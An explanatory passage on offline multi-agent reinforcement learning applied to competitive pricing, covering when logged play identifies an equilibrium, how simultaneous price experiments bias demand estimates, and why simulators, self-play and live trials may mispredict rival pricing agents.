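In equilibrium, both shops run promotion 1 if the missing share is 0% and promotion 2 if it is 100%. More records of the other three combinations would not help A decide. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses these payoffs to prove that records of equilibrium play are not enough to identify the equilibrium. The records must also cover what happens when either side alone does something else. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*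 (2022) applies a similar condition to games with more players, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, as in pricing.

A shop can vary its own prices, but it cannot control its rival's and often cannot see everything the rival does. Even random price experiments can lead to the error described earlier, in which a firm's demand model leaves out the rival's price. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, explain that sellers may experiment at the same time because they use the same repricing service or because a platform limits when prices can change. Take the two firms from earlier sections, which have no costs and each sell 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price. Suppose that whenever one firm tests a price 1 higher, its rival's price happens to be 0.5 higher on average. A firm that cannot see its rival's price will conclude that raising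 its own price by 1 loses only 1.5 sales, although it would lose 2 if the rival's price stayed the same. If both firms make this mistake, their prices settle at 4 instead of the Nash price of 3.33.

Even a complete table of payoffs would not predict how a rival's agent will respond to a new policy. The records contain its responses to the old policy, and it may respond differently to the new one and then keep learning. A simulator does not solve this problem, because its designers have to decide how rivals behave. Training against copies of the firm's own agent does not solve it either, because pricing agents that coordinate well with their training partners often fail to coordinate with new ones.

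Even a live trial can miss how rivals respond. Their agents may not react if a firm changes prices on only 1% of its products. They may also take much longer to adapt than a typical trial lasts, as the year-long delay at German petrol stations suggests.
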